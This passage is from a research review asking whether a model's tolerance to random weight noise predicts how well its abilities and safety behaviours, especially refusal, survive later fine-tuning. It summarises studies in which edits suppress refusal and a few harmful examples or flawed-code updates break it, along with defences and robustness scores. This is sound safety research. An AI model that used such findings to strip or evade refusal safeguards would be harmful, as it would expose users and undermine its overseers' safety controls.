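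If the distances in Chen and colleagues' table are correct, fine-tuning does far more harm than random noise for the distance it moves the weights. In the AdamW model, fine-tuning on code moved the weights by 1.1 and did more damage than noise about 250 times as large. This could happen if fine-tuning moves the weights along directions of much higher curvature than average. Chen and colleagues had expected ordinary fine-tuning to do less harm than noise, because it is meant to improve the model.

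Other researchers have used flatness to reduce forgetting in image classifiers that learn a series of tasks. *C-Flat++* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) limits both the highest loss and the steepest slope near the current weights, because SAM can settle in a sharper minimum. *Beyond Sharpness* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the part of SAM's uphill move that comes from random variation between batches. Adding this method to one that replays old examples raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 42.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. On the simpler CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 62.6%, well within the variation between runs, while ordinary SAM lowered it to 60.9%. Flatness seems to help in this setting, but the gains are small and uneven.

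### Learning rates before and during the update

A high learning rate reduces later forgetting when used in pretraining but increases it when used in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights at several learning rates. Among versions with the same training loss on the new data, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original model's. A noise test run before the update cannot predict this difference, because its result does not depend on the fine-tuning rate the developer then chooses.

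A low learning rate in pretraining may increase forgetting because it allows training to settle in sharper regions, where the loss has higher curvature. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½cw², where w is the distance from the minimum and c is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηc)w. If c is 30 and η is 0.1, each step multiplies w by −2, and training moves further from the minimum. If η is 0.05, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and training settles. Training is stable only when c is below 2 ÷ η, so halving the learning rate doubles the maximum curvature. This limit is exact only for simple gradient descent and is a rough guide for language models, which train on random batches with more complicated algorithms.

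Rofin and colleagues looked for this effect in copies of five language models saved during pretraining. The developers of two models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, had kept the learning rate constant for much of training and then lowered it. Sensitivity to noise was flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, not the amount of pretraining alone, drives overtraining.

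A direct test did not confirm this. They resumed SmolLM3's training from a saved copy for 2,000 steps, keeping the learning rate constant in one run and lowering it to zero over the second half of the other. Sensitivity was similar in both runs and even fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that the different training text affected the result, and acknowledge that they have not shown causation. Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they set the learning rates themselves and found that both the peak rate and the length of annealing changed how much noise damaged the model and how much it forgot.

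### Does longer training narrow the basin or widen it?

Springer and colleagues found that models become more sensitive to noise as pretraining continues. In experiments that differed in several ways, Chen and colleagues found that the basin around their GPT-2 model gradually widened. They suggest that continuing to train after the loss stops improving might make a model more robust to later fine-tuning.

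| | Springer and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 15 to 90 million weights | 127 million weights |
| Pretraining | About 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight (30-million-weight model) | About 160 tokens per weight by the end of the main experiment |
| Noise | Scaled to the spread of the starting weights | Equal on every weight |
| Score | Rise in perplexity at a fixed noise level | Width of the basin on a plot |
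| Learning rate | Lowered to zero in every run | Different stages of one training run |
| Fine-tuning from each stage | Yes | No |

Model size is an unlikely explanation, because Watts and colleagues found that AdamW models with up to 150 million weights grew more fragile with longer training. The type of noise doesn't obviously explain it either. Neither group increased the noise as the weights grew, so growing weights should have affected both similarly. Watts and colleagues did scale the noise to the trained weights, and their results agree with those of Springer and colleagues.

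The score could matter more, because Chen and colleagues rescale many of their curves to run from 0 to 1, which can make a basin look wider even when noise does more damage. Suppose the worst loss on the plot is 10. If noise raises an early model's loss from 5 to 6, the rise covers 20% of the range from 5 to 10. If the same noise raises a later model's loss from 3 to 4.2, the rise is larger but covers only 17% of the range from 3 to 10. It is uncertain whether rescaling affected the GPT-2 plot in this way.

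The learning rate may explain part of the growing sensitivity. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero by the end of every run, so longer runs took more steps at low rates. Watts and colleagues used lower peak rates for longer AdamW runs. For their 60-million-weight model, the peak fell from 0.001 with 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 with 192 billion, and they found separately that a lower peak increases forgetting. However, a falling learning rate should also narrow the basin within a single run, so it cannot explain why Chen and colleagues saw the basin widen.

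The most likely explanation is that the two groups studied different stages of training. The main GPT-2 experiment ended at roughly the number of tokens per weight at which Springer and colleagues began. A basin could widen while a model first learns, then narrow as training continues or the learning rate falls. The widening curves may also come from the noise-trained model, in which case they show only that the training method worked. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by saving copies of a model throughout a long run at a constant learning rate and testing each copy before and after annealing, with the same noise and the same fine-tuning.

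For now, the evidence that sensitivity grows with long pretraining is stronger, because it comes from models of several sizes and includes fine-tuning, while the evidence for widening comes from plots of one model. The disagreement is not evidence against noise tolerance as a predictor of forgetting, because Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune earlier checkpoints of their model to see whether they forgot more.

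### Shared causes and pretrained abilities

Changing the pretraining recipe can change both noise tolerance and forgetting without either affecting the other. SAM and a higher learning rate alter what a model learns as well as how sharply its loss curves. Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, which rules out the simplest shared cause, a difference in loss, but such models can still have learned different features. Weak dropout greatly improved noise tolerance but made forgetting worse, which suggests that noise tolerance alone is not enough to reduce forgetting.

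A noise test may therefore work for the kinds of training recipe researchers have checked it on but fail for a new kind. Developers have some reason to trust it when choosing between peak learning rates, but much less when comparing a model trained with dropout to one trained without it.

Almost all these experiments also tracked pretraining loss or general test scores, and none tested whether a behaviour added by fine-tuning, such as refusal, survived a second, unrelated update.

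## Experiments on behaviours added by fine-tuning

A behaviour added by fine-tuning can be much more fragile than an ability from pretraining. How much of the behaviour survives depends on how the model acquired it and on what the next update trains. Researchers have measured how well many added behaviours survive, but they have almost never measured the same behaviours' tolerance to weight noise, so most of the evidence on whether noise tolerance predicts survival is indirect.

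### Early exposure in pretraining

Feng and colleagues varied how much of the data for a later skill also appeared in pretraining. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text. They mixed none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a music dataset into the pretraining data, using datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. They next trained each model on the full music dataset until the loss on held-out music text stopped falling, then fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of chemistry text.

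The models with more early exposure forgot less during the chemistry fine-tuning, regardless of dataset size, even though their music loss right after the music training had hardly differed from that of the other models.

Those models had also trained on more music in total, so in a second version of the experiment each model trained on every music text exactly once, either during pretraining or afterwards. Moving music into pretraining made the music loss worse right after the music training but better after the chemistry fine-tuning. Anyone who tested the models only before the chemistry fine-tuning would therefore have picked the less durable ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to put some of the music in pretraining and some afterwards. They also report that retention improved consistently as the pretraining share grew, which suggests that the case for dividing the music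 rests partly on the poor initial performance of the models with the largest pretraining share.

They repeated the comparison on four sequences of tasks that covered instructions, music and chemistry, and compared models that had learned the final task equally well. Early exposure improved retention in all four. In models with a billion weights, it again improved retention of music and of Tülu-3, a broad set of instructions, but made no noticeable difference for FLAN, another set of instructions.

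Adding replay or dropout to the music training also helped the small models. Replay here meant mixing 1% general web text into the music data, and dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training. At a billion weights, dropout still improved retention but replay had little effect. In the GPT-2 experiments by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, weak dropout during pretraining improved noise tolerance but worsened forgetting. The effect of dropout may depend on when developers use it, or on its form, which also differed between the two studies.

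In the billion-weight models, the ranking of the training recipes was already clear after 6% of the final fine-tuning and stayed the same to the end. As a simple alternative to the noise test, a developer who has the data for an update could train on a small part of it and see which behaviours are lost.

### Why a noise test could miss the benefit

Feng and colleagues explain early exposure with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used to explain overtraining. Some of its features are equally useful for every task. Others, called inconsistent features, need one strength for music and another for web text and chemistry. Specialised features matter only for music.

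If pretraining includes no music, the specialised features stay at zero, and later music training cannot move them from zero because in this network a feature at zero receives no gradient. The network can then learn music only by changing the inconsistent features, which chemistry training changes back. If pretraining includes even a little music, the network can learn the specialised features, and chemistry training does not change them because chemistry data never activates them.

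Neither group worked out what a noise test would show in this situation, but their formulas can be combined. In Springer and colleagues' analysis, the damage from weight noise is proportional to the total strength of the learned features. Suppose an inconsistent feature needs a strength of 6 for music and 1 for everything else, and a specialised feature needs a strength of 2 for music. Suppose also that two networks stop their music training at the same loss.

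| | No early exposure | Early exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent feature after music training | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Specialised feature after music training | 0 | 2 |
| Music loss after music training | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Damage from weight noise (relative units) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Music loss after chemistry training | 29 | 25 |

The network with early exposure is 22% more sensitive to noise but forgets less. Noise damages every feature the network uses for music, while the update damages only the features that chemistry also uses. Real models are not linear networks, so the example shows that a noise test can wrongly predict which network forgets less, but not how often this happens.

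Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect of familiarity in OLMo-2, a released 7-billion-weight model with copies available from before and after instruction training. They fine-tuned the instruction-trained copy on chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of the instruction examples. The loss rose least on familiar examples, meaning those the earlier copy had already predicted well. Among examples with similar losses before the chemistry training, it rose about a quarter as much on familiar ones as on unfamiliar ones.

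This ranking succeeds within one model and uses only information from before the update, but it ranks single examples rather than whole behaviours. A noise test would be worth running only if it did better, at least for developers who still have the earlier copy.

### Other training histories

How a model acquires a behaviour also seems to matter at larger scale. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared two released versions of Qwen3-32B trained to behave better in scenarios testing for murder and exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data or of the model itself). One version received only alignment fine-tuning, while the other was first trained on synthetic documents about the intended values, a step called midtraining.

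Both versions were then trained further on Qwen's own answers to ordinary instructions. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement (retention of 0.12), compared with 39% (0.61) for the version with midtraining. Scores on difficult science questions recovered during the same training, so a check of general ability would not have revealed this loss. Each result comes from a single training run.

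Early exposure can make unwanted behaviour last too. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), some models were pretrained on data whose misaligned share fell from 80% to 5%. At the end of pretraining, they produced less misaligned text than models given the opposite order, but later fine-tuning removed less of it. The scores before the update were again misleading, although another set of results in the paper shows negligible differences after fine-tuning.

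Reinforcement learning may also make a behaviour more durable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to show beneficial traits, then fine-tuned to give bad health advice. It got worse at health questions, but its scores on broader alignment tests fell much less than those of a version given the same fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning. The paper acknowledges that any extensive reinforcement learning might have had this effect, whatever traits it rewarded.

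The most closely matched models are two small networks in *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), which had perfect test accuracy, similar training loss and weights of the same overall size. They differed in entropy, roughly a measure of how many settings of the weights give the same loss. Both then trained on a mixture of the original data and random data. The high-entropy network still had about 95% accuracy on the original task after memorising the random data, while the other, trained with AdamW, lost much more. Updates did less damage when the new data resembled the original task. High entropy sounds similar to a wide basin, but this experiment added noise to the training data, not the weights.

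### Curvature during reversion

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* examines what happens when a fine-tuned model goes back to training on pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, on a mix of fine-tuning and pretraining data. They varied the proportion of fine-tuning data in the mix, which the paper calls concentration. They then trained the model on pretraining data alone, in a reversion phase. At each step, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term.

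The curvature term became more important as concentration rose. The fine-tuning loss also became steadily sharper along the direction of the reversion steps. A behaviour can therefore fade even when its gradient does not conflict with the pretraining gradient.

This supports the theory that curvature causes forgetting, but it is weak support for a random noise test, because the extra sharpness was specific to the direction of reversion and random noise barely moves the weights in that direction. Measuring the curvature along a trial step on pretraining text, much as Watts and colleagues did along fine-tuning updates, would probably reveal the sharpness.

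The experiment compared different ways of training one behaviour, not different behaviours in one model. Concentrating the new data may also have changed things other than curvature. For example, a model fine-tuned only on new data may move further from its pretrained weights, so returning to the old data could undo more of the change.

### Edited facts

An edited fact makes a useful test case because researchers know exactly what they added and often where they put it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, changed 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, and compared them with 100 facts the model already knew. They used four editing methods:

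- ordinary fine-tuning of one layer;
- ROME, which calculates a change to one layer where the fact seems to be stored;
- MEMIT, which spreads changes over several layers and edited ten facts at once in this experiment;
- MALMEN, which trains a second network to calculate the changes.

They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, simple factual statements, film review classification or instructions. They removed training texts that shared key words with the facts, so that the new data would neither contradict nor reinforce those facts.

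All the edits initially worked, but the edited facts usually survived fine-tuning less well than the facts from pretraining, even though the model was much more confident about the edited ones. After a ROME edit, it gave the new answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the right answer to a fact from pretraining. Editing reduced the model's accuracy on the pretraining facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed after all four kinds of fine-tuning.

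One edit made the model name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, raising the probability of "Apple" to 0.992. That probability fell to 0.297 after less than half a pass through the web text and to 0.049 after 1.2 passes. The model's most likely answer became Intel rather than Microsoft, the correct answer. This fits the general finding that forgotten edits were replaced by related words, not by the original fact.

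The update also affected which editing method produced the most durable edits. Facts edited with ROME were among the least durable after fine-tuning on web text, film reviews or instructions, but the most durable after fine-tuning on factual statements. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the format of the prompts used to edit it, and factual statements have a similar format. A noise test run before the update gives only one ranking of the methods, so it could not have correctly predicted the order for both web text and factual statements.

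Retention also depended on which layers the update changed. In another experiment, Wen and Zhang made the edits in layer 10 and then fine-tuned only five neighbouring layers at a time. Retention was lowest when those five layers were centred on layer 10. In a separate test with edits in layer 1, fine-tuning only the layers after the 40th preserved the edited facts as well as those from pretraining. Facts from pretraining were much less sensitive to the choice of layers, perhaps because the model stores them more widely. If a developer knows which layers an update will change, it would make sense to add noise to those layers alone, because noise throughout the model would give the same forecast for an update to layers 8 to 12 as for an update to the last few.

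### Edits that suppress refusal or shorten answers

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested two behaviours that they had written into the weights of five chat models. One edit suppressed the refusal of harmful requests and the other made answers shorter. They then trained the edited models further with either supervised fine-tuning on general instructions or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Retention is the share of the edit's effect that remained after this training, so low retention of suppressed refusal means that the model had started refusing again.

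| Model | Suppressed refusal, supervised | Suppressed refusal, reinforcement | Brevity, supervised | Brevity, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

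Glass and colleagues think that the content of the training explains the pattern. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which directly opposed the first edit, while few examples opposed brevity. The reinforcement learning also discouraged harmful answers, but the signal was sparser. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning generally preserves edits better. Glass and colleagues did not vary the number of refusals in the data, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

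Each edited model had a single noise tolerance before the two kinds of training, but Qwen3-14B kept 15% of the suppression after one and 98% after the other. A test that uses no information about the update therefore could not have predicted both figures.

Comparisons between models look more promising. After supervised fine-tuning, the five models ranked in the same order for both behaviours, with Llama-3-8B keeping the most of each and SOLAR the least. Two unrelated rankings of five models would match exactly only once in 120 times, although three of these models are closely related. Some property of the models may make different added behaviours more durable, and noise tolerance is one candidate. But the training may also have changed the weights of SOLAR and Qwen more than those of the other models, which a noise test would not reveal.

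### Correcting for drift

An update can also change a behaviour in models that never received the edit. Supervised fine-tuning raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 60% to 79% in the unedited SOLAR model and from 4% to 62% in the edited copy. After this training, the edited copy still refused 17 percentage points less often than the unedited one, which is about 30% of the edit's original effect, although its retention of −0.04 suggests that nothing was left.

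Making this correction for all five models raises the mean retention of suppressed refusal after supervised fine-tuning from 0.31 to about 0.38. It lowers the mean retention of brevity after reinforcement learning from 1.03 to about 0.86, because reinforcement learning also shortened the answers of most of the unedited models.

Subtracting the change that the same later training causes in the original model can alter an experiment's conclusion. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several methods of training models to stop following cues in their prompts. On Gemma models, 125 steps of harmless instruction training appeared to undo between 19% and 45% of the improvement, depending on the method. But the original Gemma model also followed cues more after the same 125 steps. Once the researchers subtracted that increase, they could not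 distinguish any method's lost improvement from the variation between random seeds.

Experiments that compare noise tolerance with retention need the same control. Otherwise, a noise test could seem to fail because it did not predict a change that would have happened even without the added behaviour.

### An unchanged edit with a changed behaviour

When the suppressed refusals returned, Glass and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit. If E is the change to the weights made by the edit and U is the later change made by fine-tuning, the share of the edit reversed is

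−(U · E) ÷ ‖E‖²

The dot product U · E is negative when fine-tuning moves the weights back along the path of the edit. The share of the edit that fine-tuning undid would be 100% for a complete reversal, but it averaged 0.09% across the 20 runs and never exceeded 0.79%. A related measure tracks how far the edited part of the model returned to its original strength. Recovery of the edit by this measure did not correlate significantly with recovery of the behaviour (r = 0.23).

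A behaviour can change while the edit that produced it stays intact, because the behaviour also depends on other weights. For example, suppose a model gives short answers when the sum of two weights, p and q, is above 1, and long answers otherwise. Both weights start at zero, and an edit raises p to 3. Fine-tuning then lowers q to −3. The sum returns to zero and the answers become long again, but p is still 3, so the share of the edit reversed is zero.

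Glass and colleagues suggest that the models developed other ways of producing the old behaviour, or reused ones they already had, but did not identify them. Fine-tuning changed the edited part of the model 2.9 times as much as in comparisons with random directions, but the change was nearly at right angles to the one that would have undone the edit. Random noise would not have been concentrated there.

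Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusal without erasing the internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests that refusal seems to depend on. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this distinction with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals. The researchers fitted the probes to the original models and applied them unchanged after fine-tuning. In one set of 40 low-rank fine-tuning runs, 22 weakened refusal, but the probes could still distinguish harmful requests in those runs. An assessor who checked only the edit or the internal signals would have missed these failures. A noise test should therefore score the model's behaviour, not whether a known internal feature is still present.

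### Noise tolerance and retention across several behaviours

No published study appears to have measured both noise tolerance and later retention for several fine-tuned behaviours of one model. Feng and colleagues, Glass and colleagues, Wen and Zhang, and de la Fuente and Conmy all measured retention without adding noise to the weights.

Badkur and Dak added Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scaled separately for each block of weights, and found that the model's abilities declined at different rates. At a noise level of 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its instruction-following score but only 45.1% of its school mathematics score. They did not fine-tune the model to see whether instruction-following also lasted longer than mathematics under further training.

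Refusal was much harder to measure. The standard deviation of its score across random draws of noise was 67.6% of the mean, compared with less than 13% for the other abilities. To get a standard error of 10% of the mean, a tester would need about 46 draws for refusal and at most two for the others. One would expect a spread this wide if refusal depended on a few sharp directions, but it could also come from a score that changes abruptly at a threshold.

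The method of scoring also affected the results. Badkur and Dak added heavy noise to one part of the model and tested it on multiple-choice questions. When they compared the probabilities the model gave each possible answer, it kept 47.4% of its original score. When it had to write an answer, it kept only 4.4%, mostly because its text contained no recognisable answer. Even the higher of the two scores may be close to what guessing would earn. If the original score was 68%, for example, the model would have kept a score of 32%, and guessing among four options earns 25%.

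Chen and colleagues came closest to linking robustness to noise with retention. They measured basins for several behaviours of one model and conjectured that harmless fine-tuning will not cause forgetting as long as it stays inside the basin. In support, they found that harmless fine-tuning directions did no more damage than random ones. But they did not test whether the behaviours with the widest basins survive best. Their conjecture also depends on knowing which updates are harmless, and Guo and colleagues' results show that harmless-looking instructions can break refusal.

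Existing methods allow a direct test. Researchers could add several behaviours to one model, measure the noise tolerance of each, apply an unrelated update, and check whether the behaviours that tolerated the most noise also survived best. They could use a copy without the behaviours to correct for drift. With 16 behaviours, a rank correlation would have to be above about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, so a test with only four or five could detect only perfect or near-perfect agreement. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with several kinds of update, since Wen and Zhang's ROME edits went from among the least durable to the most durable when only the fine-tuning data changed.

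## Comparisons of released models

Anyone can add noise to the weights of a publicly released model without training their own. Researchers who did this found that noise tolerance varied widely between models and between abilities of the same model. Few then fine-tuned the models to see which abilities lasted, and those who did got conflicting results.

### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues found that each of their four chat models sat in a safety basin, a region of weight space where random changes left refusal intact until it collapsed at the edge. Refusal therefore survived small random changes, even though a handful of training examples can break it. They saw the same shape when they judged the answers with a classifier instead of searching for refusal phrases, and when they switched to a second set of requests covering 11 prohibited uses.

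They thought this basin shape was unique to safety, because Llama 2's scores on multiple-choice questions about algebra, history and foreign policy changed only gradually under noise. Chen and colleagues later found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well, and attribute the disagreement to their own use of pass-or-fail scores instead of likelihoods. Having a basin therefore doesn't distinguish refusal from other abilities.

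Even random changes don't always break behaviours in the same order. When Peng and colleagues shifted Llama 2 by a quarter of each layer's norm in one random direction, it complied with a harmful request but still solved a simple sum. After an equal shift in the opposite direction, it refused the request but failed the sum, wrongly answering that information was missing. This is only one pair of prompts, but averaging over many directions would hide such differences.

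### Four models ranked, two fine-tuned

Peng and colleagues used VISAGE, their average score for refusal under random noise, to rank four models that scored almost the same on an ordinary refusal test.

| Model | Harmful requests complied with before any noise (of 520) | VISAGE, default system prompt | VISAGE, Llama 2's prompt | VISAGE, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | No default | 90.40 | 81.10 |
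| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 85.32 | 85.32 | 80.68 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.2) | 6 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna-7B (v1.5) | 13 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 73.56 |

The published ranking puts Llama 3 first, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. It uses each model's default prompt, except for Llama 3, which has no default and was given Llama 2's. Vicuna ranks above Mistral if every model is given Llama 2's prompt or if none is given a prompt, so the order of these two depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

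The researchers then fine-tuned only Llama 2 and Vicuna, using small sets of harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with afterwards.

| Training examples | Llama 2, 80 requests | Vicuna, 80 requests | Llama 2, 520 requests | Vicuna, 520 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 85.2 | 89.2 |
| 50 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 96.7 |

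On the full set of 520 requests, Llama 2 complied less often than Vicuna at every amount of data, as its higher VISAGE score predicted. The gap shrank from 21 requests after 10 examples to 7 after 100. On the smaller set, the models tied after 100 examples because both complied with every request.

Two models are far too few to support Peng and colleagues' conclusion that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance, whatever the data. A random score would put two models in the right order half the time, and repeating the test with more data on the same pair adds little evidence. Fine-tuning all four models would still have given weak evidence, since a random ranking of four would be right one time in 24. VISAGE also did no better here than the plain refusal test, which predicts the same order because Vicuna complied with more requests than Llama 2 before fine-tuning. The gap of at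 most 4 percentage points on the full set is small beside the 32-point range that Lee and colleagues found between random seeds.

The experiment also doesn't test retention in the usual sense, because the harmful examples were meant to remove refusal. Llama 2's higher noise tolerance gave it little protection, since 10 examples were enough to make it comply with 85% of requests.

The outcome also depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on the 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, the model still refused almost everything. Its VISAGE score before training was the same as when they used the harmful examples alone. They explain that the harmful examples alone moved the model out of the basin while the mixture kept it inside, and that a model stays safe as long as it stays inside. But the basin is by definition the region where the model is safe,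 so this describes the result without explaining it.

### Basins of different widths in one model

Chen and colleagues compared four abilities within each of three chat models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and a Mistral model (8 billion). In Llama and Qwen, the basins for refusal and general knowledge were about equally wide, and the basin for coding was narrower. In Mistral, the basin for refusal was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. The researchers infer that harmless fine-tuning is likely to make Llama and Qwen forget coding before other abilities, and that Mistral may be more prone to lose its refusals.

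Ranking abilities within one model avoids many of the problems of comparing models, because all four abilities come from the same weights. But Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models to check whether coding was lost first.

The ranking also depends on how much change counts as a failure. On the plots for Qwen, coding looks the most fragile because its score falls early and far. But under the strict definition of a basin, which allows no change, Qwen's refusal is less robust than its general knowledge or mathematics, because the refusal score stayed constant only up to noise of σ = 0.001, while the other two stayed constant up to 0.0015.

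Basin width may depend on the test as much as on the ability. Chen and colleagues report that easier tests tend to have wider basins, and many different responses count as a refusal, whereas a program has to work to pass. In three models that handle images, they found that reading text in images had the widest basin, while interpreting charts, harder reasoning and safety had narrower ones. They suggest that abilities added late in training are more fragile, but refusal in Llama and Qwen doesn't fit this explanation, because it also comes from later training and has a wide basin.

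Another group's results allow a rough check of whether basin width predicts retention. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Llama and Qwen models with low-rank adapters on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses. They measured three abilities before and after training, but did not test coding.

| Score (%) | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
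|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered safely | 98.6 | 74.5 | 100.0 | 75.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 60.2 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 52.0 | 51.2 | 53.0 | 55.0 |

Safe answers fell by about 24 points in both models, while scores on the science questions changed by no more than 2. If basin width predicted retention, refusal should have lasted about as well as general knowledge. The check is imperfect because Chen and colleagues used a different test of general knowledge, and other training data might have given a different result. Still, the data was ordinary, and the noise test would not have predicted the largest loss in either model.

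### Noise compared with the path of an update

In Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues also compared random directions with the directions that training takes. The random directions all gave nearly the same curve. The worst-case shifts they tested destroyed every ability in Qwen, Llama and Mistral, so a worst-case test with shifts of that size cannot rank models or abilities.

The three real updates fell between these extremes. The benign update was the official long-context version of Qwen, chosen on the assumption that its training data resembled the original data. Along that direction, the abilities held up about as well as under random noise. Ordinary fine-tuning used Alpaca, a set of general instructions that differs more from the original data, and the basins became narrower with steeper edges. Training on harmful data made refusal collapse quickly but left general knowledge, mathematics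 and coding intact.

Coding has the narrower basin and failed first under noise, but refusal failed first under the harmful update. This doesn't contradict the inference about coding, which covers only benign fine-tuning, so anyone using the noise test has to know beforehand that the update will be benign. The benign example was also favourable, since a developer is unlikely to publish a version that has stopped refusing.

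Chen and colleagues plotted these curves by scaling each update to the same length as the noise. Noise of σ = 0.003 is about 80 times as long as even the larger Alpaca update, so most of the Alpaca curve shows what would happen if training had continued in a straight line far past where it stopped. The curve is better evidence of the direction's above-average sharpness than of how much the fine-tuned model forgot.

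Another comparison used two sets of programming examples with the same prompts, one with hidden security flaws and the other with safe code. Moving Qwen's weights along the flawed code's gradient broke refusal much sooner than moving them along the safe code's gradient, although general knowledge held up equally well in both directions. The gradients therefore distinguished two updates for which a random noise test would give the same prediction.

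### Defences judged by VISAGE

Some researchers now use VISAGE to judge methods of protecting or restoring refusal. Bach and colleagues (2025) compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on Dolly. Vaccine prepares a model for later training by perturbing its activations during safety training, and SaLoRA adds a fixed module to keep new training from altering safety features. Their own method repairs the model after fine-tuning by raising the loss on harmful answers, and uses curvature estimates to limit the damage to the new task.

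| Method | Harmful answers without noise | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

A model's VISAGE score can rise simply because the model refuses more often before any noise is added. This could account for much of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and restoration. It cannot explain the 24-point gap between SaLoRA and restoration, which differ by only 1.9 points without noise. Restoration therefore seems to make refusal more tolerant of random weight changes. Bach and colleagues conclude that it also makes refusal more robust to adaptation, but they don't report fine-tuning the restored model again to test this.

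In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured VISAGE before and after an update. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 Dolly examples, chosen either at random, for having the largest gradients, or for having gradients close to the median. An example with a large gradient changes the weights a lot, usually because its short answer is far from the long one the model tends to give.

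| | Qwen: VISAGE | Qwen: harmful answers | Llama: VISAGE | Llama: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| After, largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| After, random examples | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| After, median gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

Qwen began with a higher VISAGE score than Llama but gave more harmful answers after all three updates, so the score ranked the models wrongly on ordinary data. This is again only one pair of models, and the researchers set the range of noise separately for each model, so the two starting scores may not be comparable. The choice of examples mattered more than the choice of model. It changed Qwen's share of harmful answers by 12.6 points, while the two models differed by at most 3.3 points on the same kind of data.

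An appendix to the 2026 paper states that breaking a model's alignment takes a larger amount of harmful data when the model has a higher VISAGE score. The results of Peng and colleagues don't establish this, because both of their fine-tuned models had already lost most of their refusals at the smallest amount they tried.

In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues trained the models on four tasks in turn: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, ordinary fine-tuning left Qwen with 36.7% harmful answers and Llama with 44.2%. Qwen had the higher original VISAGE score, so the original scores predicted which model would do better for this kind of training but not for the earlier kind.

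This experiment doesn't show whether a defence that raises VISAGE also protects refusal against the next update, because it reports harmful answers at the later stages but not VISAGE scores. Choosing examples with median gradients reduced harmful answers to 10.2% in Qwen and 18.3% in Llama. But the researchers chose the data this way at every stage, so the benefit may have come from gentler later updates rather than a wider basin.

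VISAGE scores can't be compared directly between papers either. Qwen scored 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly in the 2025 paper and 57.0 after training on random Dolly examples in the 2026 paper, which used different training settings and noise ranges.

### What else differs between models

Even if noise tolerance correlated with retention across a large set of released models, the reason would be uncertain, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

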